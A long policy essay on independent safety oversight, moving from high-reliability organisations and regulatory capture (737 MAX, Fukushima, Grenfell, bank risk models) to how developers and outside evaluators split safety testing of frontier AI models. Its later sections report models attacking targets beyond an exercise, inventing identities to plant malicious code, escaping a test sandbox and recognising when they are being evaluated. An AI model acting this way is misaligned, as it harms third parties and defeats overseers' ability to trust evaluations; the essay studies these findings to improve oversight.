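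It is also unclear how good these organisations' safety records were. Roberts had proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't, and calling it highly reliable if the count reached tens of thousands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any surviving organisation would pass this test, since a hazardous plant could conceivably fail at any second. They prefer accident rates for a given activity over a given period, and say that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Its flying has therefore become far safer, but better decks, landing aids and aircraft must account for some of the improvement.

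The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and trouble spreads faster than operators can understand it. Extra safeguards make such systems more complicated. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

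Scott Sagan tested the two views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the high-reliability view to do well there, but found a long series of close calls. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false alarms from safety devices and backup warning systems had nearly started nuclear wars. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a history of near misses can support either side, because it may show that everyone was lucky or that the remaining defences worked well.

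Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow. He placed nuclear weapons and airliners among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners very rarely crash. Mining, which ranks fairly low on his chart, has historically been very dangerous. They think he was wrong to classify whole industries, because engineers can design a simpler or more complicated system for the same job.

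Their main objection to the high-reliability researchers is that the organisations they studied had an easier problem. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that these organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Space shuttle engineers, by contrast, had studied foam loss for two decades without fully understanding it, and at any time the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems that hadn't been completely resolved.

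Dulac and colleagues add that safety rarely conflicts with other goals on a peacetime carrier because the flights are for training. They argue that performance suffers in combat, and cite the Enterprise running aground and the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. Neither example supports this well, since Rochlin and colleagues link the grounding to a demanding exercise off San Diego, not to combat, and the Vincennes was a cruiser, not a carrier. But the grounding suggests that a crowded schedule can weaken good habits even in peacetime.

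### Practices that survive the objections

Having a dozen people listen for mistakes is probably the hardest practice to transfer, because it depends on them knowing what correct operation sounds like. Shuttle engineers saw anomalies on every mission and couldn't easily tell which ones mattered. More listeners with the same understanding of the foam would have made the same judgement. Separating the people who do the work, as the carrier does with its four braking engines, depends less on complete knowledge, although it protects more against individual slips than against shared misconceptions.

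The right to stop work without punishment is at least as useful with unfamiliar technology, where nobody can write rules for every danger. Managers can grant it much more easily when a delay has minor consequences. A sailor who halts landings for ten minutes in peacetime inconveniences some pilots, but an engineer who halts a shuttle launch may disrupt a budget in Washington. Promising not to punish people for stopping helps little unless managers have also planned for the delay.

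Rewarding people for reporting their own errors costs little and makes sense with almost any technology. It would have helped more with the foam, which produced no trail of worried memos, than with the O-rings, whose erosion engineers had reported repeatedly and the organisation had explained away. Reports need to reach somebody who can act on them and doesn't answer to the person running the schedule.

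Separate technical authority therefore has the strongest support of the practices discussed here. SUBSAFE had it and NASA twice went without it, so the comparison includes a failure as well as a success, unlike the original carrier research. But the two organisations also differ in many other ways. Separation also changes only who decides. If an independent authority had inherited 3,000 waivers, it would have had to ground the shuttle or approve most of them, and approving them could have normalised faults just as the programme did.

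SUBSAFE's demand for evidence also holds up, but only for claims that someone knows how to test. A shipyard can prove that a weld is sound, but in 2002 no one could have proved that foam would not damage a shuttle's wing. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, that lack of proof would have been a reason not to fly. Managers will find such a rule intolerable if it covers everything, which is a good reason to apply it only to a short list of failures that must never happen, as the Navy does.

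La Porte's outside watchers are valuable when they can insist on an answer. Blomberg's panel could describe the danger but had no say in whether the shuttle flew. The politicians who could have slowed the programme wanted it to stay on schedule. A watcher with authority over launches would also have had to accept responsibility for delays.

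## Keeping the overseer independent of the organisation it oversees

An overseer with the power to stop a launch does little good if it wants the launch as much as the organisation does, or if it knows only what the organisation tells it. People often call both problems regulatory capture, but an honest overseer that merely lacks information isn't captured in the strict sense, and rules against lobbying or conflicts of interest won't help it.

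### Routes to capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of capture, that industries seek out regulation and usually get rules that suit them. A rule that keeps competitors out may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars a year. The firms have good reason to lobby and give money to politicians, while customers have little reason to notice. Occupational licensing was one of his examples, since people already in a trade gain when the state makes it harder to join.

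Stigler's theory concerns prices and competition, and it fits safety less neatly because shutting out newcomers is a different fault from approving dangerous products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, observes that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep rivals out. It also predicts pressure from other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools and media companies. Those groups would probably push a regulator to be too strict, so an overseer can lose its independence without becoming lax.

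Capture can also happen when staff move between the regulator and the industry. Ali Bahrami managed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office that certified large aircraft. In 2013 he left for the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, and in 2017 he returned as the FAA's head of aviation safety. Such moves don't prove favouritism. An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on it, but may also want to impress it with tough, expert work. Regulators need people who know how the industry works, and banning these moves would rule out many of the best candidates.

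An overseer can come to share the industry's outlook without anyone acting improperly, which makes a shared outlook harder to detect than a job offer. People who work on certification every day are likely to notice its delays much sooner than the problems it misses. In 2012, after Congress had told the FAA to work with industry on how it certifies aircraft, Bahrami and a Boeing employee jointly chaired a committee on the subject. Following the committee's advice, the FAA made plans to expand the approvals it delegated to manufacturers.

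The last route to capture is dependence on the regulated firm for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for the companies concerned. It names fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all of them. Even an overseer that is incorruptible and hostile to the industry will approve a dangerous product if the evidence it receives leaves out the danger.

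### When each side relies on the other

Dependence does the most harm when it is mutual, as it was between the nuclear companies and their regulator before Three Mile Island. The firm treats the overseer's approval as proof of safety, the overseer bases that approval on the firm's tests, and nobody checks independently.

An overseer's skill does not help with faults it receives no evidence of. In the earlier illustration, a developer would find 80 per cent of faults if it worked alone, and it loses little when an outsider finds one. If it believes the outsider will catch 80 per cent of the faults it misses, it searches less and finds only 32 per cent itself. Suppose the outsider does catch 80 per cent of the faults it has evidence of, but works only from the developer's test reports. If one missed fault in ten leaves any trace in those reports, the outsider catches just 8 per cent of the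 missed faults. About 63 per cent of all faults then reach the public, compared with 20 per cent without an outsider. These numbers are invented, and few firms would slacken so far.

Two lithium batteries on Boeing 787s caught fire in January 2013. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites the accident investigators' conclusion that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of a battery fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment and missed the omission. Reviewers tend to judge the argument they are given, and it is much harder to notice what that argument leaves out.

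### How delegated approval worked at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a new MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions.

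The FAA has to find that a design complies with its safety rules before an airliner can enter service. It has let people in industry make some of these findings for more than 50 years. Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers, who were either company employees or independent consultants. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, which gives the authority to a unit within a company and leaves the FAA much less say over who works in that unit.

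Boeing's unit had about 1,500 employees, whom the FAA called authorised representatives. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office also had to cover Boeing's other airliners, and each aircraft programme had two technical staff.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or critical designs for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The tasks it delegated late included safety documents about MCAS, flight-control software that was both new and critical. The FAA would have paid more attention to MCAS if Boeing had classified it as safety-critical, but Boeing hadn't.

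Even the FAA's checks on the delegates missed the important matters. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2015 that these checks often found minor problems, such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers warned that a company under financial pressure would not always make the right findings, and that later audits would be unlikely to catch its mistakes.

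### Facts about MCAS that did not reach the FAA

The House committee reviewed about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. The table compares what Boeing staff knew with what the committee could establish about the FAA.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing passed this on |
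| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and no evidence shows that the FAA heard of it |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a version of MCAS with more power at low speed | Officials agreed the same day to drop MCAS from the pilots' manual, and learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
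| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about MCAS and faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discounted | The representative did not tell the FAA |

FAA guidance assumes that a pilot responds to such a fault within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result, which appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to share those documents, and the committee accepted that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent. They had to report whether the design complied with the FAA's requirements, but nobody had told them to report every concern.

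Boeing also had a strong financial reason to keep the FAA's attention away from MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. Southwest had ordered 200, so an FAA decision that MCAS called for such training would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that contract. This is a very high K in the earlier illustration, which can lead a company either to search harder for faults or to hide them, and Boeing's conduct looks more like hiding.

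The representatives were badly placed to resist pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also discouraged representatives from contacting the FAA except on narrow technical points.

Information also failed to reach people inside Boeing. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, trusted the engineers' advice when he approved the stronger version of MCAS in 2016. He told the committee he had not known that it relied on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second result. More FAA staff would not have solved this problem, because even the person who approved the design lacked the facts the FAA needed.

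### The committee's verdict and later changes to delegation

The House committee concluded that the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" resulted from regulatory capture. The best evidence for capture in the strict sense is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56 per cent thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The failure over MCAS looks more like ignorance, because the officials who let Boeing take it out of the manual did so thinking the system was weaker than it was.

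Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* says that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". But the main findings about delegation don't depend on the Democrats. An international panel of aviation authorities, which the FAA had commissioned, had already concluded that the office overseeing Boeing might be too small and that its engineers couldn't properly assess MCAS.

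Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individual engineers an aircraft manufacturer chooses for its unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work break the law. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA can't delegate findings on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. For MCAS, those assumptions included the four-second response time.

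In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault. The following month, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against its representatives. For instance, a manager could still affect a representative's salary.

The FAA had also taken back the final inspection and certification of each new MAX in 2019, and of each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing again, and the two issued certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement creates a rare chance to measure the effect of delegation. If airlines later found more defects in aircraft certified during Boeing's weeks than during the FAA's, the difference would be hard to blame on the design or the factory, provided nobody had scheduled the aircraft that were easier to certify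 for particular weeks.

### Fukushima and regulation as homework

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down in March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami cut off their power. Japan's parliament set up an inquiry and in July 2012 published *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the ten commissioners held 900 hours of hearings and found that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture.

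NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it had reason to want the plants open even without pressure from TEPCO. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. TEPCO had not prepared for this, and NISA had not required it to. Unlike the regulator in the MCAS case, NISA had the crucial fact but was unwilling to act on it, so better access to TEPCO's records wouldn't have helped.

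The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident compares Japanese regulation to homework, in which the regulator sets an exercise, the operator completes it, and a pass counts as a guarantee of safety. The review contrasts this with American rules that set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leave the operator to work out how to meet it. This slightly oversimplifies the difference, because the inquiry into Three Mile Island had accused American operators of also equating passing with being safe. But an objective, like the general duty in Britain's 1974 Act, at least makes the operator look for dangers itself.

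World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports that the parliamentary commission singled out no organisation and blamed Japanese culture. That explanation is too broad to be much use. The FAA and Boeing gradually developed a similar relationship in a very different culture. A government can, however, change an arrangement that places the regulator inside a ministry with a stake in the industry.

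### Certificates at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding and insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examined certificates for the products and the decisions of the firms that chose and fitted them.

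The British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, had issued certificates for two products used on Grenfell Tower: the cladding panel, Reynobond 55 PE, and Kingspan K15 insulation. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, had issued them for K15 and for another insulation product, Celotex RS5000. The inquiry found that such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool". A designer could reasonably take one as an independent verdict, but the certifiers depended heavily on information from the manufacturers. Arconic, which made Reynobond, had withheld fire test results showing that the panel performed much worse when bent into the shape later used at Grenfell.

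The people who might have questioned the certificates also relied on one another, and each additional firm gave the others another excuse not to check. The inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought the materials' safety was someone else's responsibility. The cladding contractor expected the architect, the fire engineer or the council's building inspectors to object if anything was wrong.

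The argument over responsibility continued after the report. Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* quotes Celotex as saying that construction professionals had designed the façade and selected its components. That is true but incomplete, because those professionals could answer that they had relied on product information from companies like Celotex. Such a chain of reliance needs at least one person who is required to test the finished combination, since every certificate at Grenfell covered a product rather than the wall involved in the fire.

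### Banks that measured their own risk

Accident inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, so they can't show how often dependence on a firm's information leads to a bad result. Bank regulation provides better evidence on this. Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks could use their own statistical models to estimate each loan's risk, which helped determine how much capital the loan required. A lower estimate meant less capital and usually a higher return for shareholders.

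Germany introduced these rules in stages, so *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under the new approach with loans under the old one, in which regulators set the risk weights. It found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that the banks with the most to gain did so the most. An earlier version of the paper estimated that actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For a bank that predicted 100 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, a gap of that size would mean 150 to 200 defaults.

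The gap was larger at the banks that profited most from it. Honest mistakes with the new models could produce a gap, but not this pattern. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the model-based approach, although the models rated these loans as safer. Their lending staff seem to have judged the risk more accurately than the banks reported it to the regulator. This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers could wait and count the defaults.

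*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), a review of the research, reports that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits the banks' discretion, as one would expect if familiarity encourages leniency. The review favours simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which sets a bank's minimum capital as a share of its total assets, regardless of their risk. This gives banks much less to manipulate, but it also gives them a reason to prefer risky loans, which require no more capital than safe ones. Regulators can reduce this problem by combining a leverage ratio with risk-based rules.

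An AI developer also gives its overseers estimates, such as how often users will get past its safeguards. An overseer could ask for these as numbers before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. A single wrong estimate would mean little, but errors that nearly always favoured release would suggest the same bias as at the banks.

### The case for delegation

Delegation is easier to defend than these cases suggest, because aircraft makers know their own products in more detail than any regulator can. Civil aviation authorities around the world delegate for that reason. According to figures the House committee cites, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. If the FAA did all that work itself, it would have to hire many of the same engineers, who would gradually lose touch with current designs.

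Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over roughly the two decades before the Lion Air crash. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. Delegation was extensive throughout, so it evidently doesn't lead to disaster in most aircraft or most years.

The record is weaker evidence about whether delegation itself is safe, because it reflects better engines, pilot training and air traffic control, among other things. It also covers American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign ones. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head told an international audience that there had been one fatality in ten years. The second MAX crash had happened two months earlier, and the two crashes had killed 346 people in a model the FAA had certified.

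The MAX affair partly supports the argument from expertise. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and a representative raised related concerns about faulty readings the following year. An FAA engineer with less knowledge of the aircraft might never have thought of them. Delegation had put capable people where they could spot the problem, but they also needed protection from their employer and a duty to tell the FAA when colleagues dismissed a serious concern. The choice of tasks matters too, because a regulator can probably delegate 94 per cent of them safely if it keeps the right 6 per cent.

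### Influence on AI policy and dependence among evaluators

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. They were less concerned about rules that shut out competitors, which was Stigler's original subject.

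These are informed opinions, and nobody has measured how different policy would be without the companies' influence. Agenda-setting still matters because it can affect an otherwise independent evaluator. If developers persuade everyone that only a few dangers count, an honest evaluator will test for only those dangers and accurately report that the model passed. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research from sources independent of the industry.

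External evaluators depend on developers for access to any model whose weights aren't public. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less time or poorer access next time, and an evaluator may soften its wording to avoid this without being asked. Large tests also take a lot of computing power. METR, for example, has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, though not payment for its evaluations.

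An evaluator's reliance on developers for staff is the hardest of these dependencies to remove, because few people have worked on frontier models outside the companies that make them. Former employees are useful because they know where a developer's testing is likely to be weak, but they may share its assumptions and still own its stock. An evaluator can require staff to disclose or sell their stock. Shared assumptions are harder to address, and hiring some people from fields such as aviation safety or auditing would help only if the evaluator gave them time to learn the technology.

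An evaluator that has to depend on a developer's information can at least ask for what the developer would not volunteer. Before it starts, it could request the worst results from internal tests and a list of the concerns that staff raised and managers rejected, and ask a senior manager to confirm in writing that both are complete. At Boeing, that request would have covered the ten-second simulator result and the representatives' concerns about the sensor.

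## Dividing AI safety tests between the developer and outsiders

An evaluator can ask for a developer's worst internal results only if the developer ran tests that could produce them. So before each release, someone has to decide which tests the developer should run, which ones outsiders should run, and which ones need both.

### Five questions for each risk

The answer differs between risks, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one separately.

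1. Who may lawfully handle the material? Some tests require a security clearance.
2. Who knows the subject well enough to write the test and judge the answers?
3. Who can get at the thing that needs testing? It may be a version of the model that refuses nothing, the model's written reasoning, or the company's own code.
4. Who can finish before the release decision, with time left to fix a problem?
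5. Who gains least from a good result?

A developer or outside evaluator may be unable to run a safety test because the law prevents it or because they lack the necessary knowledge, access or time. If only one of them can run the test, that party should do so and the other should review the method and results. If both can run it, both should, preferably with different methods. If neither can, the developer doesn't know how large the risk is and shouldn't treat the lack of bad results as evidence of safety.

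The tester's stake in the result matters most where the result depends on judgement. People can argue at length about whether a model's answer about a virus was dangerous, but rarely about whether it broke into a server. The party with less to gain from a release should therefore decide what counts as a pass.

### Who tested the latest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is unusually detailed about outside tests. It covers the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions "external testing" only for AI research. The table therefore also uses Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 and, for the newer Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*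 (2026). Loss of control here means a model acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

| Risk | GPT-6 Astra | Claude models | Outside result before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Both: OpenAI and SecureBio | Inside for Opus 5.5, whose summary mentions no outside test | Yes for Astra |
| Nuclear | No such category | Outside only in earlier cards, unclear since May 2026 | Not public |
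| Cyberattack | Both: OpenAI and Irregular | Both for Opus 5: Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Loss of control | Both: OpenAI, UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Both for Mythos 5.2: Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR | Yes, but some work on Astra was unfinished |
| AI research automation | Inside only | Both for Mythos 5.1: Anthropic and METR | Yes for Mythos 5.1 |

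"Yes" means that outsiders tested before release, or that their results appeared in the card published with the model. The people deciding on the release may still have received the results too late to act on them. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

An early test can also miss the version people end up using. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI changed the model's safeguards to fix a problem, and said its own programme of outside attacks had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

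Google's public commitment to outside testing is looser. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves most of the choice to Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists nuclear information among the risks it covers, but that model is about ten months older than Gemini 4 Argon.

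### Biology and the shared question set

OpenAI's test of practical virology uses 322 questions from SecureBio, which also runs its own virology test on the same model, Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra answered 55.8 per cent correctly. SecureBio measured 57.8 per cent on what appears to be the same question set, after excluding questions the model refused to answer. Human virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. The similar scores suggest that both organisations ran the test properly, but they are not evidence that the questions measure the ability to make a weapon.

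SecureBio also helped write the long virology tasks that Anthropic used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One small non-profit's view of what makes virology difficult has therefore shaped tests at two competing developers. SecureBio adds more independent evidence when it runs a test that the developer does not already run. For example, it asked Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra that refuses nothing reached 83 per cent of the published performance, up from 69 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

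The results differ most on refusals. In OpenAI's own test, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe biology requests, and 0.970 on requests that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. In SecureBio's test, the model with its safeguards refused only 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The gap shows how much the results depend on who chooses the dangerous requests. It doesn't prove OpenAI's figures wrong, because the two tests used different requests and, as SecureBio has noted, the answers a model gives vary in how risky they are. An outsider with no product to launch should choose the requests, while the developer runs the tests it can repeat on every version.

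Chemical weapons have received much less attention than biological weapons. OpenAI puts them in the same category as biological weapons but uses biological tests to judge the whole category. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had no internal or external tests of chemical risk for Sonnet 4.5. A developer that checked only whether it and outside evaluators had both tested "chemical and biological" risks would miss the lack of chemical tests.

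### Cyberattacks and what insiders found

OpenAI's staff found a cyberattack capability that its outside evaluator, Irregular, had not. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with strong defences.

OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had adapted the attack to the official release.

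OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on attacks against hardened targets. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular for this test, it might have rated the model too low and released it with weaker safeguards. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant slightly different things by "hardened", and Irregular tested without internet access. But a long, expensive attempt on a single target is easier for a developer, which has the model, the computers and the staff in one place.

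The search for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had a similar outcome. Four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, and the company added defences against them. Its searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of their search used roughly 200,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the outside firms, because they may have tested after OpenAI had added some of those defences.

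A developer also can't count on the same outsiders to test its next model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists cyber evaluations by Irregular and by the British and American government institutes. The equivalent section of the card for Astra, a more capable model, lists only Irregular. The institutes may have tested Astra's cyber abilities without OpenAI reporting it. Still, a developer should plan to run the most demanding cyber tests itself and use outsiders to try methods its own staff haven't considered.

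### Nuclear risk and the government partner

According to its 2025 system cards, Anthropic did not test its models for nuclear or radiological risks itself. It relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level scores and guidance. Anthropic didn't publish the results.

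It is unclear whether this arrangement continues. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) each have a section on radiological and nuclear risks. By May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed its evaluation areas under the Responsible Scaling Policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card doesn't mention nuclear weapons either. These summaries don't show whether the NNSA still tests every model or Anthropic has decided that the risk no longer needs a formal test.

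Relying on the NNSA for questions about weapon design was justified because it has the classified knowledge and doesn't profit from a model's launch. A developer's staff might be unable to tell whether an answer was correct, and if they wrote realistic questions, they could produce secret material themselves.

The developer can still test safeguards itself, because checking whether a model refuses an obvious request for help with a nuclear weapon requires no clearance and can be repeated with every version. Its staff can also track the model's performance in related unclassified subjects, such as reactor physics, and ask the NNSA to test early if scores jump. Without some of this work, a developer would have no results of its own to rely on if the partnership ended or the NNSA was late.

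Anthropic could make the arrangement easier to judge without revealing anything about weapons. It could publish which version of a model the NNSA tested, when the agency finished, and whether the agency objected before release.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI found a problem with Astra that didn't appear in OpenAI's closest equivalent test. AISI simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, about 12 per cent. In some runs it invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust before offering them malicious code. Other AI models simulated the internet and the targets, so nobody was harmed. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets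 in only 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI had tested for similar behaviour by placing a vulnerable internal service, which the models were not authorised to attack, next to a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the service in 59.6 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. A developer that saw only this result could easily conclude that it had solved the problem.

Developers tend to keep improving a model until it does well on their own tests, which makes those tests less likely to reveal anything new. An outsider's unfamiliar test is most useful at that point. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how one test related to the model's training and to add a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

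AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in the test environment. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the finding is much less worrying. However, AISI pointed out that in past security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

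When models recognise tests, both internal and external results are harder to interpret. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 51 per cent at the maximum. Apollo therefore didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's intentions.

Anthropic also has difficulty telling whether a model has become safer or only better at recognising tests. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which required breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of cases, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being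 tested, so either explanation could account for the lower rate.

Adding another tester with another artificial scenario won't help much with this. OpenAI's most natural test replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had already given to AI systems. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these, although the method differed from Apollo's. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders don't normally have such records, so it would probably be most useful for them to specify what to look for and for the developer to run the search. Embedded evaluators could supervise it.

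### AI research automation

OpenAI relied on its own tests to judge whether Astra could automate AI research. In one of the five tests, the model had to solve 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It scored 78 per cent, below the level OpenAI uses to indicate High capability. An outsider couldn't have built this test without the company's code.

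Outsiders can test the same ability in other ways. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's safety evaluations, describes how METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Claude Mythos Preview before release. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Mythos Preview also showed poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing and drew overconfident conclusions. The evaluators had so little time that their results are only a lower bound on what the model could do.

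Anthropic also asks whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development, which only the company can measure directly. It found no sustained doubling with Opus 5.5, and reports that outside testing supported its judgement that the model is far from replacing its researchers. An outsider could go further and check the company's records, which is worth doing because a developer has an unusually strong interest in the answer. A high rating could bring restrictions on tools that its researchers want to use.

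### The gap before release

A developer's staff use a model before the public does, while outside evaluators often receive it only when it is nearly final. Until then, only the developer's own checks cover the model, which may already be writing the company's code and running its experiments.

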